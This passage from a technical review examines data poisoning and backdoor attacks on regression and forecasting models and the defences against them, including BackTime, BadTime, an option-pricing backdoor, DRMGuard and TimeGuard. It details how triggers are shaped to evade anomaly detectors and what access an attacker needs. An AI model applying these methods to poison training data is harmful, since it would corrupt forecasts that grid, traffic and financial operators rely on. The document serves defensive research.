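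Part of this failure comes from the defences' settings. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the defences that need a fixed rejection rate to reject 40 percent of the records, because up to 45 percent could be false. When only 5 percent are false, such a defence discards more than a third of the genuine records even if it catches every false one. In a separate, fairer test on artificial data, TRIM was given the exact number of false points, but it still began to miss some when they made up about 24 percent of the data.

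A negative gain also doesn't prove that a defender should do without TRIM, because the comparison holds the attack fixed and a defender can't know beforehand which attack will come. An undefended model remains open to aggressive attacks, which do more damage than stealthy ones. But the results do show that a filter can make the model worse while hiding the problem.

### BayesClean

TRIM and SEVER fail once the false points have pulled the model so far that genuine points look like the outliers. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which asks how uncertain the model is before deciding what counts as an outlier. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range for each prediction instead of a single number. For a record with inputs x, the variance of the prediction is

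$$s^2=\frac{1}{\beta}+x^{\top}\Sigma\,x$$

The first term is the estimated noise in the data (β here is the noise precision), and the second reflects uncertainty about the model's weights, with Σ as their covariance. When false and genuine records contradict each other, the noise estimate grows and the range widens. BayesClean accepts records within 0.5s of the prediction, flags those between 0.5s and 1.5s away for inspection, and rejects those farther away. In the experiments it rejected the flagged records too. The two limits stayed the same for every data set and every share of false records, so the defender doesn't have to guess how many records are false.

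A simplified version with ordinary least squares solves the second example. Half of s comes to between 0.34 and 0.40, depending on x. The three false points are 0.54 away from the line, so the defence rejects them along with (4,4) and (5,5). It keeps (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and the slope returns to 1. (The rule as printed in the paper compares the size of the output with the size of the upper limit, not with the distance from the prediction. Taken literally, it would keep all three false points here.)

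In the experiments, BayesClean performed about as well as the other defences when few records were false, and better than most of them when more than 20 to 30 percent were. Another defence, DUTI, also did well except on the Boston data, but it needs a small set of records known to be clean. With neural networks, some of the gains, including some of BayesClean's, were still negative.

If genuine records follow a normal distribution around the prediction, the narrow 0.5s limit keeps only 38 percent of them. A company with millions of loan records could still have enough data, but a hospital with a few hundred patients might not, and rare but genuine patients would be among the first removed. The attacker in these tests also did not know about BayesClean. An attacker who did could place the false records inside the 0.5s limit and use more of them, so the results may not hold for long.

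### How strong an attacker is realistic?

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that the attacker knows the training data, the input columns and the model. Knowing the exact data may matter less than this assumption suggests. When Jagielski and colleagues built false records from substitute data, most attacks did about as much damage as those built from the real training data, although one on the house-price data lost more than half its effect. Substitute data would also give a stealthy attacker a rough idea of the clean line and the scatter around it, which the attacker needs to estimate the risk.

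The share of false records is the more doubtful assumption. Jagielski, Wen, Weerasinghe and their colleagues all stopped at 20 percent because, they argue, attackers rarely control more. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reply that much training data comes from sensors, that a few suppliers make most of these sensors, and that a flaw in one device model lets an attacker into thousands of them with little extra effort. That is plausible for a utility whose meters all run the same software (the section on energy covers the poisoning of grid-optimization models). It is much less plausible for the warfarin data, which came from 59 contributors. An attacker would have to corrupt about 15 contributors of average size to control a quarter of the records.

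In all the experiments above, the attacker also poisons the data only once, before training begins. If the operator retrains every week, the attacker can watch how the model responds and adjust. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate an upper limit on the harm such an adaptive attacker can do when each new record has a fixed chance of being false. So far they have done this for estimating an average and for binary classification, but not for regression.

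Forecasting models pose a further problem for defences that filter records. The data sets above consist of separate rows, so 1 percent of false rows means 1 percent of false training examples. In the year-long load record from the first section, each training example covers 192 hours. If 1 percent of the hours are false and scattered at random, about 85 percent of the examples contain at least one of them, which leaves TRIM without the clean majority it needs. If the same 88 hours form a single block, they affect only about 3 percent of the examples. To judge how hard false readings will be to filter out, a defender therefore needs to know where they are as well as how many there are.

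## Planting backdoors in regression and forecasting models

Unlike the poisoning attacks in the previous section, a backdoor should leave a model's clean error almost unchanged.

In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a neural network that outputs the price of a financial option. Numerical solvers are slow to price complicated contracts, and a network trained on a solver's answers is much faster. The option in the test gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed "strike" price, and becomes worthless if the share price falls to a set barrier. The network's five inputs are the strike and the barrier (both relative to the share price), the time to expiry, the volatility and the interest rate.

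The training set holds 200,000 correctly priced options. The attacker adds 2,000 or 4,000 more at 1.5 times the correct price, all from one small region of the inputs. In one version, the strike is nearly twice the share price, the barrier is just below the share price, expiry is 2.25 to 2.75 years away, volatility is between 16 and 26 percent, and the interest rate is between 4.5 and 5.5 percent. Only about one of the 200,000 genuine options would fall in this region by chance, so nearly all the training examples there are mispriced.

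The trigger is therefore a particular set of market conditions, each of which looks ordinary. The attacker waits until the other inputs are in the trigger region, then moves the volatility into range. Li and colleagues suggest that fake bids on the options market could do this, because traders deduce volatility from option prices.

### Why the correct samples matter

The attacker also adds correctly priced options around the falsely priced ones. Li and colleagues call this step necessary. The network's output changes continuously with its inputs, so it can't jump from the correct price to the false one at the edge of the region.

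Suppose the correct price is 10 at every volatility, and the attacker wants the model to output 15 when volatility is between 16 and 26 percent. If the nearest correctly priced sample is at 36 percent and the network interpolates linearly between 26 and 36 percent, an option at 31 percent gets a price of 12.5, even though it is well outside the target range. A correctly priced sample at 27 percent would confine the slope to between 26 and 27 percent. In a regression model, every partial shift like this is an error in the output that somebody could notice. A classifier's internal scores also change gradually, but its label changes only when one score overtakes another, so smaller shifts don't affect the label.

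The table shows the results for two positions of the volatility range. An attack counts as successful if the network's price is between 1.4 and 1.6 times the correct one.

| Middle of volatility range | False samples | Correct samples added | Success rate | Clean error (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.0307 |
| 21% | 2,000 | 0 | 97.0% | 0.0399 |
| 21% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 96.5% | 0.0315 |
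| 31% | 2,000 | 0 | 95.2% | 0.0291 |
| 31% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 84.9% | 0.0372 |
| 31% | 4,000 | 12,000 | 95.7% | 0.0301 |

The attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time without any surrounding samples, so calling them "necessary" is too strong. Adding 8,000 of them removed most of the increase in clean error in the first position, but worsened both the success rate and the clean error in the second.

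The test was also poorly suited to this question because it measured clean error on 10,000 randomly drawn options, and only about one of those would land in or right around the false region, where a spill would occur. The placement of the correct samples may have mattered too. Under the paper's formula, each one has to fall outside the region's range for all three of expiry, volatility and interest rate, so they are all at the region's corners and none are along its sides.

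The attacker could have chosen any of infinitely many false prices, not just 1.5 times the correct one, which is a problem for defenders. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the same problem for models that take images as input. The owner of a pricing network can at least check a suspicious price by recomputing it with the solver, whereas the owner of a forecasting model can't check a forecast of tomorrow's demand until the actual demand is known.

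### How BackTime builds its trigger

BackTime, by Lin and colleagues, was the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several channels at once. In the basic scheme described in the first section, the attacker must choose when to insert the trigger and what shape to give it.

To choose which moments to poison, Lin and colleagues ran a test on PEMS03, a record of traffic from 358 detectors on Californian highways in five-minute steps. They trained a clean model, sorted the moments into ten groups by the size of its error, and poisoned one group at a time with the same simple trigger. The backdoor worked best where the clean model's errors were largest, so BackTime poisons those moments. Perhaps the recent data there give little indication of what comes next, so the trigger has more influence on the forecast. Part of the effect may also come from the measure, which compares the attacked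 model's distance from the target pattern with the clean model's. Where traffic is erratic, the clean model's forecast is probably farther from the pattern to begin with, so the attack can reduce the distance more.

In the main tests the trigger covers four time steps and the target pattern seven. If t is the first step of the pattern and b is the last untouched value before the trigger, the attacker writes

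$$X[t-4:t]\leftarrow b+g,\qquad X[t:t+7]\leftarrow b+p$$

where g is the trigger, p is the pattern, and each bracket includes its first step but not its last. (The original paper prints g in both places, which would write the trigger where the pattern belongs. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, give the pattern's formula correctly.)

Suppose a detector last counted 200 cars and its counts have a standard deviation of 100. The trigger is limited to 0.2 standard deviations, or 20 cars, and the pattern to 0.4, or 40 cars. A trigger of +10, −15, +12 and −7 turns the next four counts into 210, 185, 212 and 193. A cone-shaped pattern then makes the forecast 200, 213, 227, 240, 227, 213 and 200. This forecast is wrong if traffic is about to double, but the attacker can't use it to fake a traffic jam.

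A small neural network, the trigger generator, produces a different trigger for each moment. It first takes the Fourier transform of each attacked channel's whole record, keeps the 200 lowest frequencies, and extracts features from them. It compares the channels by these features to build a graph with stronger links between similar channels. The generator then reads the six values before the trigger in every attacked channel and mixes information along the links, on the assumption that a trigger that works on one channel will probably work on similar ones. It uses no later values, so an attacker could run it on a live stream.

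Left to itself, the generator kept making its triggers larger, presumably because a forecaster learns a big disturbance more easily. Lin and colleagues therefore pass its raw output ĝ through a function that can't exceed the limit Δ:

$$g=\Delta\cdot\tanh(\hat g)$$

They also penalize triggers whose values don't sum to roughly zero. A trigger that sums to zero has to go both up and down, so it resembles the jitter in real traffic counts. The four values in the example sum to exactly zero.

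### Training the generator

Finding a good trigger is a nested problem like the one in the previous section. BackTime's attacker doesn't know the victim's model, so they solve the problem approximately with a stand-in forecaster. The stand-in first trains on clean data until it forecasts reasonably well. In each round after that, the stand-in trains on the poisoned record while the generator stays fixed, and then the generator adjusts its triggers to bring the stand-in's forecasts closer to the target pattern. At the end, the attacker keeps only the poisoned record, and the victim trains a different model on it.

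In the second step, each window gets a weight that depends on how much of the attack it contains:

$$\beta=\mathbb{1}[\text{whole trigger in the input}]\cdot\eta\!\left(\frac{\text{pattern steps in the horizon}}{\text{pattern length}}\right)$$

The first factor is 1 if the input window contains the entire trigger and 0 otherwise. With a seven-step pattern and η(x) = x, the window that ends where the pattern begins gets a weight of 1. The next window ends one step into the pattern, which leaves six steps to predict, so its weight is 6/7. The weights continue down to 1/7, so each poisoned moment contributes seven training windows to the generator.

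The paper describes η as a decreasing function with η(0) = 0 and η(1) = 1, which is impossible. The experiments use η(x) = x, which increases. "Decreasing" probably means that the weight decreases over time, as the pattern slides out of the horizon.

### How well BackTime works

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on three forecasting models (TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer), each of which took 12 time steps as input and predicted the next 12. FEDformer also served as the attacker's stand-in for the target model. The attacker poisoned 3 percent of the time points in 30 percent of the channels.

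Those percentages understate how much data the attack changes. Each poisoned time point involves 11 overwritten steps, so up to a third of the steps in the attacked channels, or about a tenth of the whole training record, could be false. The actual share is lower if the overwritten stretches overlap.

The table shows the attack error for the cone-shaped pattern, averaged over the three models. The "random" attack inserts a single random trigger at random times. The "inverse" attack trains a forecaster to predict backwards from the target pattern and uses its output as the trigger. The "Manhattan" attack finds the stretch of the record most like the target pattern and uses the values before it as the trigger.

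| Data set | No attack | Random | Inverse | Manhattan | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 35.62 | 21.99 | 21.07 | 21.85 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 | 30.95 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 40.66 | 34.69 | 30.39 | 24.47 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 94.43 | 23.76 | 65.56 | 73.88 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 (transformers) | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 1.41 |

On the PEMS03 traffic dataset, BackTime halved the distance between the models' forecasts and the attacker's target pattern, while the error on clean data rose only from 17.27 to 18.23. The backdoored models reproduced the attacker's pattern about as accurately as they predicted real traffic.

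But the random trigger achieved three quarters of that reduction without any generator, graph or stand-in. That figure is an average, and results differed widely between models. On FEDformer, the attack error was 15.70 with the random trigger and 14.05 with BackTime. On TimesNet, the random trigger didn't lower the error (29.30, compared with 28.63 for the clean model), while BackTime reduced it to 20.83. The elaborate trigger seems to matter most for models that don't readily learn a simple one. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the PEMS03 test with a slightly different set of models, the gap was similar, with errors of 17.77 for the random trigger and 14.20 for BackTime.

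BackTime's lead is less clear in other tests. On PEMS04 it tied with Inverse on average, and on FEDformer the random trigger beat it, 16.67 to 25.92 (lower is better). Inverse and Manhattan may exceed the trigger limit, which would give them an unfair advantage. Some differences must also be due to chance, because the clean error on the weather data fell from 12.75 to 8.43 after poisoning, and false data should not make forecasts on clean data a third more accurate.

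Three of the five data sets record road traffic, and none contains prices or patient data. ETTm1, which covers the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers, is the closest to the energy industry. BackTime improved on the random trigger by only 0.18 on that data set.

Attack error doesn't measure harm. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Intention* that a backdoor trained to match its target pattern more closely doesn't necessarily do more damage to power grid operation.

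### Longer forecasts

Twelve steps of traffic data cover one hour, but planners often need much longer forecasts. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that predict 96 to 720 steps. Longer horizons make the attack harder because the influence of a short trigger fades and the target pattern becomes a tiny part of what the model has to learn. In the paper's standard setting, the pattern fills 52 of 96 future steps in a single channel. On the Electricity data, which has 321 channels, that is 52 of the 30,816 values the model learns to predict in a training example, or 0.17 percent.

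BadTime gets around the second problem by changing the training itself. It divides the model's error into three parts and gives each its own weight:

$$L=\alpha_1 L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha_2 L_{\text{pattern}}+\alpha_3 L_{\text{other channels}}$$

The first part covers clean examples. The second covers the attacked channel in poisoned examples, and the third covers the other channels in those examples, where predictions should stay accurate. Each part is a separate average, so the attacker can raise α₂ until the model learns the pattern, however rare it is.

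BadTime spreads the trigger over several channels, two in the main tests. It picks the channels with the most influence on the target channel, as estimated with a graph network, and places each piece of the trigger at the delay where that channel best predicts the target. The pieces start as copies of real data, and the attacker then alternates between adjusting them and adjusting the model. The attacker poisons two kinds of example: those whose true future already resembles the pattern the model is meant to forecast when triggered, and those whose future differs from it most. If all the poisoned examples were of one kind, the model could link the pattern to their shared features and ignore the trigger.

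Xiang and colleagues compared BadTime with BackTime on all 42 combinations of seven data sets and six models. At 96 steps, BadTime had the lower attack error in every combination. Its attack error averaged 0.288, and the clean error rose by less than 1 percent on average. BackTime had little effect at this length, with an average attack error of 0.673, compared with about 0.72 for models without a backdoor.

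The claim that BadTime extends the reach of backdoors from 12 to 720 steps is based on only one model (TimesNet) and data set (ETTh1).

| Horizon | No attack | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 steps | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 steps | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 steps | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

At 720 hourly steps, the pattern lasts more than 16 days, so the result is still striking. The attack errors also cover the part of the horizon after the pattern ends, where the model should forecast normally, so even a perfect backdoor would not bring them to zero.

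The comparison with BackTime is uneven, though. BackTime's attacker can only alter data, while BadTime's attacker runs the training and tunes two of the weights for every combination of model and data set. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the three-part error with the ordinary one, BadTime's attack error on ETTh1 rose from 0.312 to 0.561. It was 0.781 with no backdoor, so more than half of the effect depended on the three-part error, which an attacker with access only to the data could not use. The triggers also differ, because BackTime's original tests kept the trigger within 0.2 standard deviations of the last value, whereas BadTime only penalizes values outside the channel's historical range.

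Choosing the channels at random weakened the attack even more, raising the error to 0.589. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the graph network. A simpler explanation is that the network's choice usually includes the target channel, while two channels picked at random from seven include it only 29 percent of the time.

### Delayed effects

In BackTime, the false pattern begins right after the trigger, at the same moment in every attacked channel, but an attacker might prefer a delay. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tampers with traffic data at 18:00 and wants the main highway's forecast to go wrong an hour later and the side roads' forecasts to go wrong sooner.

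Their attack moves the target pattern to a later position in the training record, with a separate delay for each channel. The trigger then has to carry information about the delay. To make this possible, the generator receives an extra input that peaks at the intended starting step:

$$A[d]\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-\Delta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here Δ is the chosen delay, d ranges over the possible delays, and σ is 1. For a delay of three steps, the input is about 0.40 at step 3, 0.24 at steps 2 and 4, and close to zero at step 0. A smooth bump works better for training than a single 1 among zeros, because the generator can learn that neighbouring delays need similar triggers. Removing this input raised the attack error of Autoformer on PEMS03 from 16.94 to 30.64.

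Liu and colleagues used BackTime's models and settings. A seven-step pattern has to fit into a 12-step horizon, so the longest possible delay is five steps. On the traffic data that is 25 minutes, well short of the one-hour delay in their example.

They built two generators, one adapted from BackTime's and one that works backwards from the intended future. The first had an average attack error of 17.21 on PEMS03, compared with 22.04 for BackTime and 18.61 for Manhattan. On the hourly transformer data, its error was 2.90, slightly worse than BackTime's 2.74. The backward generator did better there, at 2.22, but as described it also uses the real future values around the pattern, which a live attacker wouldn't have.

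BackTime was bound to do badly in this comparison because each BackTime model learned one fixed delay for all channels, while the test required a random delay in each channel. The results show that the new trigger can control the timing, but not that it is stronger when the attacker wants no delay. Liu and colleagues also don't report the errors of models trained on clean data, so it is unknown how much the attack worsens ordinary forecasts. The attack can teach a model only one pattern at a time.

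### Hiding from anomaly detectors

All three forecasting papers test whether general anomaly detectors can detect the altered data. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random altered item a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Lin and colleagues ran two detectors, USAD and GDN, on BackTime's poisoned training records. USAD's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.54, and GDN's was between 0.53 and 0.65. For the delayed attack, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53 on three traffic data sets, but Liu and colleagues used only USAD, which was the weaker detector against BackTime.

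Xiang and colleagues found BackTime easier to detect than BadTime. Both detectors reached an average AUC between 0.60 and 0.80 against BackTime on three of the electricity transformer data sets, but stayed between 0.44 and 0.63 against BadTime on all six data sets tested. BackTime was easier to detect because the detectors were given a series containing both triggers and target patterns, while for BadTime they were given only inputs with a trigger. The test data differed because the two attacks assume different kinds of attacker. BackTime's victim holds the poisoned record and can inspect it, whereas BadTime's false training data never leave the attacker's computers.

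Even the higher scores would be little help to an operator, because at a setting that raised false alarms on 5 percent of clean data, the detectors caught at most 13 percent of BackTime's altered data on average. As a check, Xiang and colleagues also shifted readings by three standard deviations, and GDN detected these shifts almost perfectly on three of the six data sets. So the detectors work, but they look for unusual values, and these triggers consist of fairly normal ones. A program that looked for the same odd shape repeatedly followed by the same values might do better.

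### Who could have the access

The table compares the access that each attack requires.

| Attack | To plant the backdoor | To set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Option pricing | Add samples equal to about 5 percent of the training set | Move volatility into range when the other inputs already are |
| BackTime | Rewrite parts of the training record | Overwrite the last 4 readings in 30 percent of the channels |
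| Delayed effects | Rewrite parts of the training record | As for BackTime |
| BadTime | Run the training | Overwrite 14 readings in each of two channels |

The requirements in the first column are most plausible for BackTime and the delayed attack, because many companies train on data that they bought or downloaded, and neither attack requires any knowledge of the model. The requirements in the second column are harder to meet. On PEMS03, an attacker who needs 30 percent of the channels would have to falsify 107 highway detectors within the same 20 minutes. Someone with a laptop at the roadside could not do that, but a company that supplies both the historical data and the live feed could. A utility that buys its weather data from one vendor is exposed in this way.

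BadTime needs only two channels, which might be two smart meters, but the attacker must also be the firm that trains the model. Nguyen and colleagues consider control of training less practical than tampering with data. It is plausible when a small company outsources its training, though that company would still have its own clean data with which to retrain the model. If the firm that trains the model also runs it, it doesn't need a backdoor because it can change the forecasts directly.

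The pricing attack would suit an insider at a bank who helps generate the training prices and has a partner in the market. Using the backdoor requires no break-in, but the attacker has to wait for the right market conditions and then commit conventional market manipulation.

An attacker who can overwrite live readings could also use an ordinary input attack, without altering the training data. A backdoor should give more precise control over the forecast, and it does not require the attacker to study the finished model. None of the three forecasting papers measures this advantage by comparing its backdoor with an input attack on the same readings.

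## Detecting and removing backdoors

A company can search for a backdoor trigger in a model it bought, or try to keep a model it trains itself from learning from poisoned data. Researchers developed both approaches for classifiers, and neither is easy to apply to regression or forecasting models.

### Searching a model for its trigger

Neural Cleanse is a defence for image classifiers that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any image. In a clean classifier of handwritten digits, the ten patches should be similar in size. If a backdoor leads to the label 7, the patch for 7 is much smaller than the other nine.

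A regression model outputs continuous values, so a backdoor search has no fixed list of labels to check. Suppose a model estimates where a person is looking as two angles, each between −40 and 40 degrees. Even in whole degrees, there are 6,561 possible targets, and searching all of them at 16 minutes each would take 73 days.

A defender can instead search for the target along with the patch. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* adapted Neural Cleanse in this way and tested it on gaze models with four kinds of backdoor. Its AUROC (called AUC in the previous section) was 0.379, so a randomly chosen backdoored model looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one only 38 percent of the time. This is probably because a patch over the eyes hides the information a gaze model uses, so even a clean model gives much the same answer for every face.

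The researchers' own method, DRMGuard, never has to name the target. It assumes that a backdoored model gives the same output for every triggered image, so it looks for a small change that makes different images produce nearly identical outputs:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}\big(f_j(x')\big)+\operatorname{mean}\,\|x'-x\|_1+\lambda_2\,r$$

Here x is a clean image, x′ is the version of x that a small network with parameters θ produces, and f_j is one of the model's d outputs. The variance and mean are computed over a set of clean images, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

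The last term, r, comes from inside the model. The final layer turns a list of features h into an output:

$$w\cdot h+b=\|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha+b$$

where w holds the layer's weights, b is a constant and α is the angle between w and h. In all eight combinations of attack and data set that the researchers examined, this angle varied far less across triggered images than across clean ones. Its variance was at most 8 percent of the clean value. The term r is that ratio, and it uses all the features because a regression output adds them all up. In a classifier, a few neurons can be enough to push one label ahead of the rest. FeatureRE, a defence that relies on this, reached an AUROC of only 0.599 on the gaze models.

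The search could still produce a false result by blotting out the eyes, so DRMGuard limits changes to the pixels that affect the output most. Without either this step or the angle term, it flagged all 20 models in a test as backdoored, although ten were clean. The full method classifies a model as backdoored if the average change required is below 3 percent of the largest L1 norm (the sum of the pixel values) among the clean images.

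### How well DRMGuard works

The tests used models that estimate gaze direction or head position from photographs of faces. On the gaze data set MPIIFaceGaze, DRMGuard detected all ten backdoored models for each of the four attacks and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models. Results were less consistent on three other data sets, where the researchers tested WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. DRMGuard classified all 20 models correctly on one head-position set but missed three of the ten backdoored models on the other. On a second gaze set, it missed two backdoored models and wrongly flagged four clean ones.

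The weight λ₂ also matters. Lowering it from 800 to 600 raised false alarms on MPIIFaceGaze from one in ten to five in ten. The researchers used 800 for gaze and 100 for head position, and a defender with an unfamiliar model would have little basis for choosing a value.

To remove a backdoor, DRMGuard adds the rebuilt trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model further on them. Before this repair, triggered images moved the output of a model backdoored with WaNet to within 1.3 degrees of the attacker's target and 15.9 degrees from the correct gaze. Afterwards, the output was 15.4 degrees from the target and 3.3 degrees from the correct gaze. Further training on clean images alone left the output 4.3 degrees from the correct gaze, so adding the rebuilt trigger reduced the error by about one more degree. Both repairs need correctly labelled clean images, about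 4,500 in this case.

The researchers also attacked their own method by training backdoored models to keep the angles as varied as usual. DRMGuard still classified 95 percent of models correctly, and the attack error rose from 1.5 to 5.7 degrees. But they tested this attack at only one strength, and it did not remove the basic weakness, since every triggered image still led to the same output.

A forecasting backdoor's target can move with the level of the series. BackTime, for example, sets its target by adding a pattern to the last untouched reading. A defender would at least have to subtract that reading before comparing outputs. The DRMGuard tests include no forecasting models.

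### A trigger hunt on spacecraft data

Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe a European Space Agency competition in which 217 teams tried to rebuild triggers from 45 forecasters of spacecraft telemetry. Each backdoored model had learned to copy its trigger T into the forecast:

$$f(X+T)\approx f(X)+T$$

This relation makes up for the missing list of targets. A team could add a guessed trigger to the input, subtract the ordinary forecast from the resulting forecast, and use the difference as the next guess. The winner combined this method with gradient descent and a search over 35 simple starting shapes. On average, the winning triggers were off by 4.4 percent of the true trigger's range, compared with 15.0 percent for the organizers' adaptation of Neural Cleanse and 17.3 percent for a submission of all zeros, which only half the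 teams beat.

The teams had a clean version of the model, clean training data and the length of the trigger, help that few auditors would have. Only one of the 45 models had no backdoor, which is too few to estimate how often such a search raises a false alarm. The second-placed team entered zeros for that model by hand because its search never converged. Kotowski and colleagues suggest adding backdoors from BackTime and BadTime to future competitions.

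### Thirteen defences borrowed from classifiers

For their paper on TimeGuard, a training-time defence, Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 classifier defences to forecasting. Three of them check live inputs for triggers. The table compares the other ten with TimeGuard on the PEMS03 traffic data under the BackTime attack, with errors averaged over three forecasting models. A good defence keeps the clean error low and raises the attack error.

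| Defence | Approach | Needs clean data | Clean error | Attack error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 17.61 | 14.20 | |
| Spectral | Remove odd windows | No | 18.67 | 15.25 | 0.539 |
| TED | Remove odd windows | Yes | 18.61 | 13.95 | 0.495 |
| TED++ | Remove odd windows | Yes | 18.57 | 14.54 | 0.513 |
| ABL | Sort windows by training loss | No | 18.76 | 14.48 | 0.509 |
| ESTI | Sort windows by training loss | Yes | 19.22 | 15.90 | 0.532 |
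| IMS | Synthesize triggers, then mask parts of the model | Yes | 18.42 | 14.35 | 0.509 |
| Fine-tuning | Train further on clean windows | Yes | 18.93 | 18.20 | 0.594 |
| NAD | Imitate a fine-tuned copy | Yes | 18.58 | 18.16 | 0.600 |
| Fine-pruning | Cut idle neurons, then fine-tune | Yes | 18.69 | 19.74 | 0.623 |
| PDB | Plant a harmless backdoor | Yes | 18.97 | 22.40 | 0.639 |
| TimeGuard | Train on trusted windows only | No | 18.05 | 39.30 | 0.808 |

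The combined score is

$$\frac12\left[1+\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{A_0}{A}\Big)-\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{C_0}{C}\Big)\right]$$

where A and C are the attack and clean errors with the defence, and A₀ and C₀ are the errors without it. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. So does one that doubles both errors, which stops a defence from winning by wrecking the model. For TimeGuard, the higher attack error adds 0.64 inside the bracket and the higher clean error takes away 0.02, which gives about 0.81.

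Nguyen and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The first is dilution. BackTime poisons 30 percent of the channels, but Spectral, TED and TED++ assess whole windows, so the clean channels weaken the signal. If a measure of oddity is 3 in the poisoned channels and 1 in the rest, its average is only 1.6. IMS probably has the same problem because it looks for a trigger across all the channels at once. Poisoning every channel would test directly whether these defences recover, but the paper reports that attack only against PDB and TimeGuard. TimeGuard provides better evidence, since its score fell from 0.808 to 0.507 when it was made to assess whole windows.

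The other cause is that poisoned windows soon look normal to a defence that monitors the training loss, the model's error on each training example. Classifiers tend to learn a trigger faster than real images, so poisoned examples have an unusually low loss early on. In the forecasting model that Nguyen and colleagues examined, the losses of poisoned and clean windows converged within a few epochs (passes through the training data), so ABL and ESTI had little difference in loss to separate them by. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that overlapping windows contribute to this convergence.

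The four defences that helped noticeably all need data known to be clean. In PDB, the best of them, the defender adds a fixed trigger to training inputs and shifts their target values by a known amount. At forecast time, the defender adds the same trigger to every input and subtracts the shift from the forecast. The defender's trigger is supposed to override the attacker's. In these tests PDB was also given the length of the attacker's trigger, and it did much worse without that information.

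The detectors for live inputs barely worked. The best, TeCo, distorts an input window in several ways and checks whether the forecast reacts unevenly. Its AUROC averaged 0.551 over two attacks and three data sets, where 0.5 is chance. Under the BackTime attack on PEMS03, its AUROC was 0.478.

Nguyen and colleagues also consider such detectors too slow for live use, but the slowest took only 1.4 seconds per forecast (278 seconds for 200), and new PEMS03 readings arrive every five minutes. The detectors' poor accuracy is a stronger objection to using them.

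### How TimeGuard decides what to trust

TimeGuard trains a model on the suspect data and minimizes

$$\frac{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}\,\ell_{t,c}}{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}}$$

where ℓ is the forecast error for channel c in the window at time t, and m is 1 if TimeGuard trusts that window in that channel and 0 if it doesn't. The model still reads every channel, but training ignores its errors wherever m is 0. A false pattern in one road detector's record therefore doesn't cost the other 357 detectors their data.

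To find trustworthy windows, TimeGuard trains a second model for ten epochs to predict the past from the future. The BackTime attack varies its trigger but follows it with the same pattern, so what came before the pattern should be hard to predict from it. In each channel, TimeGuard then picks the 20 percent of windows with the lowest error in this backward prediction.

This check should fail if the attacker always uses the same trigger, because the pattern then reveals the trigger exactly. Removing the check made almost no difference against a fixed random trigger (the score was 0.868 with the check and 0.865 without it).

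TimeGuard also looks for repetition. Poisoned windows share a pattern and so resemble one another. For each window x in a channel, TimeGuard finds the K most similar windows, with K set to 20 or 32, and computes

$$S(x)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(1-r(x,x_j)\big)$$

Here r is a correlation that gives most weight to readings near the boundary between past and future. A reading two steps from the boundary gets 61 percent of the full weight, and one four steps away gets 14 percent. TimeGuard picks the 20 percent of windows with the highest S, those least like their neighbours, and its initial trusted set contains only windows that pass both checks. If the checks were unrelated, 4 percent of windows would pass both.

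Nguyen and colleagues support the search for repetition with a theorem about a simplified forecaster, which averages the futures of similar past windows. The distance between its forecast and the attacker's target is at most

$$\frac{N_b\,M\,\varepsilon}{N_p\,e^{-\gamma\sigma^2}}+L\,\sigma$$

N_p and N_b are the numbers of poisoned and other windows, and σ is the typical distance from the poisoned windows to the triggered input. M limits how far the other windows' futures are from the target, and ε is the greatest similarity between any of the other windows and the triggered input. γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and L limits how fast the target changes with the input. Tightly clustered poisoned windows (a small σ) lower the upper limit and so produce a strong backdoor, but an upper limit doesn't prove that a backdoor needs a tight cluster.

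After ten epochs on the initial set, TimeGuard trains for another 90 while the trusted share grows from 20 to 50 percent of each channel's windows. When the share reaches 40 percent, for example, TimeGuard might select the half of all windows that least resemble their neighbours in the untrusted set, then admit the four-fifths of that half with the lowest forecast error.

This later selection matters much more than the starting checks. Under BackTime, choosing by forecast error alone cut the score from 0.808 to 0.586, while skipping both starting checks cut it only to 0.799. However, because TimeGuard favors unusual windows, it would tend to treat clean windows as suspect when many of them look alike, as in records with a strong daily rhythm such as electricity load.

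### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues say in their summary that TimeGuard keeps the clean error within 5 percent of an undefended model's. Readers can check this claim in the table, which covers five data sets under the BackTime attack. GBA is a larger traffic data set with 2,352 channels, and Exchange contains daily exchange rates.

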